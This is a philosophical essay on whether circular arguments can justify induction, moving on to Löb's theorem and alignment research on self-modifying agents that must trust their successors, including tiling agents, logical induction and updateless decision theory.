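Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thinks circular arguments need less defense than this. In *Circular Reasoning* (2024), he points out that an argument from A to A is logically valid. It will not convince anyone who doubts A, which matters in a debate but not when a person is honestly describing what he believes. If Bob believes in God because of the Bible, and trusts the Bible because God inspired it, Demski thinks a critic should dispute Bob's premises rather than object that his reasoning is circular.

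Yudkowsky even counts a circular justification as slight evidence for a belief system if the circle is consistent. If the Bible named as its author an all-knowing God who is evil and deceptive, anyone who trusted the book would have a reason to stop trusting it. Finding such a conflict would lower a reader's confidence, so looking for one and not finding it must raise it, because a reasoner's present probability has to equal the probability they expect, on average, to hold after looking. Suppose someone gives a belief system a 50% chance of being true and sees a 10% chance that a check will find a fatal contradiction. If the check finds nothing, the probability rises to 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, and repeating the same check doesn't raise it further.

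By this standard, Yudkowsky's loop gets a little support, since studying the brain might have shown that brains are useless for learning about the world. But the anti-Laplacian with its record of failures also passes a check that it could have failed.

Demski also warns against counting evidence twice. Judea Pearl, who worked out how to pass probabilities through a network of connected beliefs, compared the process to people counting themselves by passing along a sheet of paper, with each person adding one to the number on it. This gives the right total if they stand in a line, but in a ring the paper comes round again and people count themselves twice. A believer can make the same mistake by letting confidence in the Bible raise confidence in God, and then letting that raise confidence in the Bible. If each lap doubled the odds, ten laps would multiply them by 1,024 without any new observation.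 The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's loop. The past success of induction, the simplicity of the universe and the evolution of the brain are not fully independent pieces of evidence, because people know about the second and third largely by trusting the first.

Demski looked for a structural difference between Yudkowsky's loop and the circles Yudkowsky rejects, and did not find a clear one. On Demski's reading, Yudkowsky mostly ends up disputing particular religious claims. The nearest thing to a difference is that Yudkowsky's loops always include some fact about how he reaches his conclusions, and extend from there to physics and biology. Demski objects that this gives beliefs about method a special status, even though Yudkowsky says questions about method are nothing special. A believer could also include such a fact by saying that God gave people the faculty of faith.

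One commenter under the essay reported another suggestion of Demski's, that Yudkowsky is relying on the difference between using a thing and mentioning it. A person may use induction to support the claim "induction works", as in "induction has worked, therefore it will work", but may not cite the claim in support of itself, as in "induction works, therefore induction works". The commenter found the distinction clarifying but admitted it was not a clear-cut test.

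It is Lake's distinction in other words, and it has the same weakness. Demski himself notes that an axiom stating a = a is interchangeable with a rule that lets one conclude that a = a. "Believe whatever this sheet says" is also a rule, and anyone who applies it to the sheet's first sentence will conclude that the sheet is reliable. Yudkowsky can still reject the sheet because no fact about helium could change what it says, but that test doesn't rule out the anti-Laplacian, which would stop trusting its own rule if the rule began to succeed.

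### What the evolutionary story can add

Biologists learned of natural selection by induction, so an anti-Laplacian could draw the opposite conclusion from the same fossils. The evolutionary explanation therefore gives a doubter no independent reason to trust induction.

Natural selection gives a reason to expect minds to be inductive, because animals that reasoned counter-inductively would have starved. Counting possible minds gives no such reason. When one reader questioned whether there are as many possible counter-inductive minds as inductive ones, another proposed putting a small frog inside an ordinary mind and training it to kick a button that reverses every inductive conclusion. One frog makes an inductive mind counter-inductive, and a second makes it inductive again, only slower. The two kinds of mind therefore match one for one, so their numbers give no reason to expect one kind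 over the other.

The story also helps people see where to be careful, a kind of self-correction that Alston thought a crystal ball might not provide. A reader brought up Nassim Taleb's argument that humans evolved in conditions where small samples were a good guide, but now live in conditions where one rare event can outweigh everything before it. Someone who accepts this should trust their instincts less about financial markets than about where to find water. People reached this correction to induction by using induction, and it makes the circular argument more useful to anyone who already reasons this way.

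In another comment, a reader asked how anyone would build a mind out of materials that kept reversing their behaviour. A mind needs memories that persist and parts that act the same way from one moment to the next. So any universe that contains an anti-Laplacian has been regular so far, at least in the behaviour of the anti-Laplacian's own parts. This is a better argument than the appeal to survival because it covers every mind and not only evolved ones, but it doesn't answer Hume's question of why we should expect past regularity to continue.

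### Criticism without justification

Karl Popper agreed with Hume that induction cannot be justified. He thought philosophers should stop trying to justify it, because science does not need it. Scientists guess at theories and try to refute them, and refutation takes only deduction. For example, one black swan disproves "all swans are white". But Popper conceded that a commitment to reason rests on a kind of faith. His student W. W. Bartley saw that this supported religious believers' favourite reply, that rationalists have a faith too. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), Bartley proposed pancritical rationalism, in which rationalists do not try to justify any position but hold every position open to criticism, including rationalism itself.

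Chris Hibbert, another reader, praised Yudkowsky's essay for arriving at Bartley's position. A commenter called Wes asked why the rule of suspecting everything should itself be exempt from suspicion. Hibbert answered that it is not, and that Bartley had spent a substantial section of his book on the best arguments he could find against his own view. In the comments on the follow-up, an admirer of Bartley considered writing Bartley's principle permanently into an AI's code, so that the AI could recover from a disastrous revision of its other principles. That might be prudent engineering, but it would put one principle beyond revision, which Bartley had set out to avoid.

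Bartley and Yudkowsky both tell people to question everything using whatever reasoning they currently have, but they disagree about the status of the beliefs that survive. Yudkowsky regards these beliefs as probably true and would assign them numerical probabilities, while Bartley regards them only as not yet refuted. That leaves too many theories to choose from, including the theory that the sun will stop rising tomorrow. Popper advised people to rely on the theory that has best stood up to criticism, and Salmon asked why. If past tests indicate how a theory will do tomorrow, Popper is using induction, and if they don't, his advice has no basis. Popper and Bartley therefore have difficulty explaining why people should trust a well-tested bridge, whereas Yudkowsky can explain it, though only with a circular argument.

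Susan Haack's position in *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993) lies between the two sides of the older dispute over the regress. She compares justification to a crossword, in which experience supplies the clues and the entries also support one another. Demski endorses a version of this view. In a passage that a later reader quoted under Yudkowsky's essay, Haack claims only that if any sign of truth is available to people, meeting her standards of evidence is as good a sign as they could have. She says that she has not used a method to show that the same method is good, and she distinguishes herself from those who use induction to defend induction. She grants that she probably can't prove without circularity that her reasons are good enough for knowledge, but she thinks they may still be good.

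Haack thus keeps the justification that Bartley gave up, and she promises less than Yudkowsky does. But she may not have avoided circularity. She too appeals to evolution to support her modest optimism about human thinking, and people learned about evolution from the sort of evidence her standards are meant to judge.

Another objection concerns the end of Yudkowsky's essay, where he writes that "The point is to win". Lincoln Cannon called this "the faith position", arguing that Yudkowsky demands justification for everything except the thing that justification serves, which Cannon took to be power. Yudkowsky himself says, more mildly, that winning requires getting as close to the truth as possible. He could add that a goal is not a prediction, so Hume's problem of induction doesn't apply to it in the same way. But he did write that everything needs justification "without exception", and if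 he examines his goals using his present goals, the contented murderer can do the same.

Wanting to win does not help anyone choose a rule, because the anti-Laplacian wants to win as well. One reader tried to supply a reason for choosing by using advice from bridge. A player who can win only if her partner holds a certain card should play as if he holds it, since otherwise she loses whatever she does. The reader concluded that people should likewise bet on a regular world, because no method would work in an irregular one. Hans Reichenbach had given a more exact version in the 1930s, and Salmon, his student, preferred this kind of defence to Black's. On Reichenbach's version, someone who keeps projecting the observed proportion of red balls will eventually come close to the long-run proportion if there is one, and if the proportion never settles, no method could find a long-run value because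 none exists.

This argument does not appeal to past success, so it avoids the circle. But it shows only that the estimate will be good eventually, and many other rules that disagree about the next ball would eventually reach the same proportion. The comparison with bridge also leaves out worlds that are neither regular in the ordinary way nor hopeless. If the colours alternate, for example, then whenever one colour is ahead, a player who bets on it loses and the anti-Laplacian wins.

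## Löb's theorem and agents that must trust their successors

The objections so far have been that a mind's endorsement of its own methods proves too little. Mathematical logic raises a different problem, because a formal system with axioms stating that all its own theorems are true is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves every statement, including false ones. Yudkowsky wrote about this result six weeks after his essay, in a post he presented as a follow-up.

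### The theorem

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. Nearly all mathematicians think it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. PA can express claims about its own proofs, because Kurt Gödel worked out how to represent formulas and proofs as numbers. Let □P stand for the arithmetical statement that PA proves P. Then □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true.

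Anyone who thinks PA is sound accepts this guarantee for every P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA itself can almost never supply it. With ⊢ for "proves", his theorem is:

If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

So PA proves the guarantee only for statements it proves anyway. The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

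1. Suppose PA proves □P → P.
2. Add "not P" to PA as an extra axiom. The enlarged system proves "not □P", that is, that PA does not prove P.
3. If PA plus "not P" led to a contradiction, PA could prove P by contradiction. So if PA does not prove P, then PA plus "not P" is consistent. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within PA.
4. PA plus "not P" therefore proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, it is inconsistent.
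6. So PA proves P.

For example, P could be "1 = 2". If PA is consistent, it does not prove 1 = 2, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove "if PA proves 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" either. Yet that statement amounts only to the claim that PA never proves 1 = 2.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence, H, that asserts its own provability in PA. H is equivalent to □H, so PA proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem PA also proves H. H is true, though it seems to have no support beyond its own claim to be provable.

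### PA, PA+1 and Self-PA

In *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* (19 August 2008), Yudkowsky compares three systems. He says one system "trusts" another if the first system's axioms include "if the second system proves P, then P" for every P.

- PA has no axioms of trust. It has rules of proof, but no general statement that these rules lead to the truth.
- PA+1 is PA with added axioms of trust in PA. If PA is sound, all the new axioms are true, so nothing goes wrong. PA+1 even proves some truths that PA can't, such as the consistency of PA.
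- Self-PA is PA with added axioms of trust in Self-PA. Löb's theorem applies to it as well, and since it has the guarantee for every P as an axiom, it proves every P, including 1 = 2.

PA+1 and Self-PA look almost alike, but the axioms added in PA+1 express trust in a fixed system that people have studied for more than a century, while those added in Self-PA express trust in Self-PA itself, which doesn't exist until they are included. Yudkowsky drew a moral for people: "As soon as you start trusting yourself, you become unworthy of trust." He advised trusting a thought because reliable rules produced it, not merely because one thinks it.

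This advice raises the question of why anyone should trust the rules. A logician who wants a reason to trust PA+1 can move to PA+2, which adds the assumption that PA+1 can be trusted, and then to PA+3. Each step requires a stronger system, so this is the regress of justification again.

Yudkowsky saw that his own circular reasoning might be flawed, since he uses induction to conclude that induction works. He reported that, despite his best efforts, he had been unable to prove this inconsistent, and he suspected that it was valid. He also allowed that Löb's theorem might not apply to it directly. Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that there is none. A better reason to think he was right is that Löb's theorem is about guarantees without exceptions. Someone who concludes that induction has usually worked and will probably keep working has not given such a guarantee, just as someone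 who thinks their memory is mostly accurate has not claimed that it is infallible.

### The Löbian obstacle

An AI that acts only on proofs would need the guarantee. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The paper grew out of workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. An agent "tiles" if it approves of building successors much like itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent that rewrites itself is a special case, because its successor is its own later version.

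The most direct design fails as follows:

1. An agent, the builder, has a goal G. It takes an action only after proving, in some system T such as PA, that the action leads to G.
2. It considers building a successor with the same goal, the same rule for acting and the same system T.
3. Building is an action, so the builder must first prove in T that building the successor leads to G.
4. It can't do this by checking the successor's actions one at a time. A successor worth building will think of actions that the builder has not thought of. The builder knows only that the successor will take an action b if T proves "b leads to G".
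5. The builder therefore needs to get from "T proves that b leads to G" to "b leads to G", whatever b turns out to be.
6. By Löb's theorem, if T allowed this step for every b, T would also prove that every b leads to G, including actions that would ruin the goal.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned the fourth step into a general requirement that a theory of trust must cover successors whose actions the builder cannot predict. They called this the Vingean Principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

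The builder can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. If the builder uses PA+1, it can trust a successor that uses PA. But the successor has the same limit, so the reasoning system gets weaker with each generation, even though a self-improving AI is meant to get stronger. An agent that starts with PA+100 gets down to PA after a hundred generations.

### Repairs within logic

One of the paper's workarounds, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number and a weakened axiom of trust. Under this axiom, if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, the statement is true of κ − 1. The axiom is safe for every value of κ. It has no effect when κ is 0, applies only to what the system proves about 0 when κ is 1, and so on.

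Suppose each agent must prove that its action causes no harm for κ steps. Because the successor will act only on such a proof, the builder can conclude from the weakened axiom that the successor's action causes no harm for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor adds one harmless step, for a total of κ, so the builder may build it.

The method's drawback is that the agents never learn how large κ is. Everything the system proves is true when κ is 0, so it can never prove that κ is at least 1, and the agents can't rule out that their guarantee of no harm covers zero steps. People outside the system can see that the argument works for every κ and conclude that the agents are safe for as long as they run. The agents can't draw that conclusion, so they still lack full trust in their own reasoning. The method also requires a goal that can be counted down in steps.

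The logician Nik Weaver tried a different repair in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He distinguishes between a statement being true and it being assertible, which roughly means that someone has the right to assert it. A system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible without becoming inconsistent, because it has no general rule for inferring P from "P is assertible". This works well for an agent that needs permission to act on a proof.

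It works less well for an agent that wants to hand over to another. Weaver's solution is to forbid the second agent to act at all, so it becomes a useful assistant that proves theorems for the first agent, but not a successor. He thought this was probably unavoidable unless someone fundamentally changed the problem.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) looks for weaker axioms about belief and knowledge, so that an agent can reflect on its own beliefs without the collapse. Any such repair must drop some inference that Löb's proof uses. This protects the agent from contradiction, but the remaining inferences may not be enough to justify building a successor.

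Abram Demski, whose defence of circular reasoning came up earlier, has stopped working on repairs of this kind. In the comments on his late 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators*, he explained that probabilistic results seem strong enough and need "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also objected to designing agents that wait for a proof that each action is safe. He thinks agents should maximise expected value instead, and that researchers should prove safety properties of the system as a whole. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

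### Why probability helps

Löb's theorem depends on exact self-knowledge. If PA proves P, then PA also proves that PA proves P. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoners, which can be slightly unsure of their own probabilities.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in the same year how this can work. They proved that one can assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities, in a way that satisfies a reflection principle: if the probability of P lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

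The sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 1/2" must have probability exactly 1/2. If the probability were lower, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of the sentence, which would make the probability 1. If it were higher, the system would be certain that the sentence was false, which would make the probability 0. The system avoids the paradox because it remains unsure whether the probability is exactly 1/2 or a tiny amount less. However, no machine could compute these probabilities, and the principle gives a system knowledge of its own probabilities but no reason to think them accurate.

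*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, comes closer to trust. It describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. The program treats these probabilities as market prices at which imagined traders can bet, each using an efficiently computable strategy. It sets the prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

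One consequence is a self-trust theorem. Suppose the program asks itself today how likely P is, given that its own later probability for P will be above p. In the long run its answer is at least about p:

P_today(P | P_later(P) > p) ≳ p.

The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, for much the same reason that Christiano and his colleagues had to leave some doubt. The program thus trusts its later opinions without first working out what they will be. It is a mathematical example of an inductive reasoner that endorses its own future reasoning without contradiction.

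The theorem holds only in the limit. It gives no bound on how long the program must run before its self-trust is reliable, and the program's early probabilities can be almost anything. The theorem also covers only what the program believes, not the decisions a builder has to make.

### Trusting one's later decisions

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected value. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Most decision theories fail this test, so the paper uses updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in.

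The standard illustration is a bet with a perfect predictor, who tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for $10. On tails, the predictor pays out $100, but only to someone who would have handed over the $10 on heads. Under most decision theories, an agent that sees heads should keep its money. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so an agent that expected to refuse would want to rewrite itself. An agent following UDT would pay, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

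In UDT 1.1, one of two versions of UDT, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start for every situation. If rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. The proof takes a few lines, because any policy with self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same actions without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no realistic agent could plan everything in one computation, and an agent that did would never have to trust a later self to decide anything.

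In UDT 1.0 the agent chooses one action at a time, so it has to rely on its other decisions, and this can go wrong. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to its other press being green, then green is worth $10q and red is worth $5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3. Such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1.

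The main theorem rules out such traps by assumption. It needs five assumptions in all:

- A self-modification changes the agent's response in exactly one other situation, and cannot force further modifications.
- Rewriting oneself to do something later is worth the same as pretending to rewrite oneself and then doing it anyway.
- The agent expects that letting its later self choose the best action will be worth at least as much as the best combination of actions it can find now.
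- The later action that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will produce.

Suppose an agent could rewrite itself at noon so that it sells a share in the evening. This is worth the same as pretending to rewrite itself at noon and then selling anyway. Pretending is an ordinary action, so the rewrite can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary action at noon and some action in the evening. The agent expects its evening self, choosing freely, to do at least as well as that combination, so it gains nothing by the rewrite.

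The agent reaches this conclusion without predicting what it will do in the evening, as the Vingean Principle requires. But the conclusion depends heavily on the third assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax". As Demski and colleagues admit, this is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They had rejected an earlier version of the theorem because it rested on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent "believes its own decisions are good". The new version breaks that assumption into more plausible parts, but the agent must still take some of it on faith.

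The theorem also applies to an agent with almost any prior. None of the five assumptions concerns sunrises, so an agent that believed in the barrel of "Yes" and "No" slips could satisfy them all. It would keep its decision procedure and continue to expect that the sun won't rise.

This matters more once the agent has limited computing power. Under UDT, an agent judges actions by its initial beliefs, but a logical inductor's initial beliefs are close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that would help. They conjecture some conditions that might achieve this but have no theorem yet. Sam Eisenstat has proved a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction.

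Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), relaxes an assumption in *Understanding Trust*, which treated self-modifying actions as a separate class with known effects that never fail. In the newer paper, the agent thinks any action has some chance of disrupting its own computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its circuits by falling down the stairs as well as by using a soldering iron. In January 2026 Demski called the paper an incremental improvement. By then he placed most of his hope in Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which he thought might help researchers define agency and alignment for an AI whose way of describing the world changes as it learns.

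*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the chess-move problem. It allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε, and shows that self-modification can then look better than the alternatives by at most ε. If the agent learns from repeated decisions, and its situation meets some further conditions, the error shrinks to zero on average. The agent can still make occasional mistakes, though, and if it permanently rewrites itself during one of them, it may be unable to learn from it.

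Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) tests its rewrites instead of proving that they will help. A language model edits the system's code, and if the new version still works when tested on programming tasks, the system archives it for further changes. Its score on one set of these tasks rose from 20% to 50% this way, but expecting a version that did well on past tasks to do well on new ones relies on induction.
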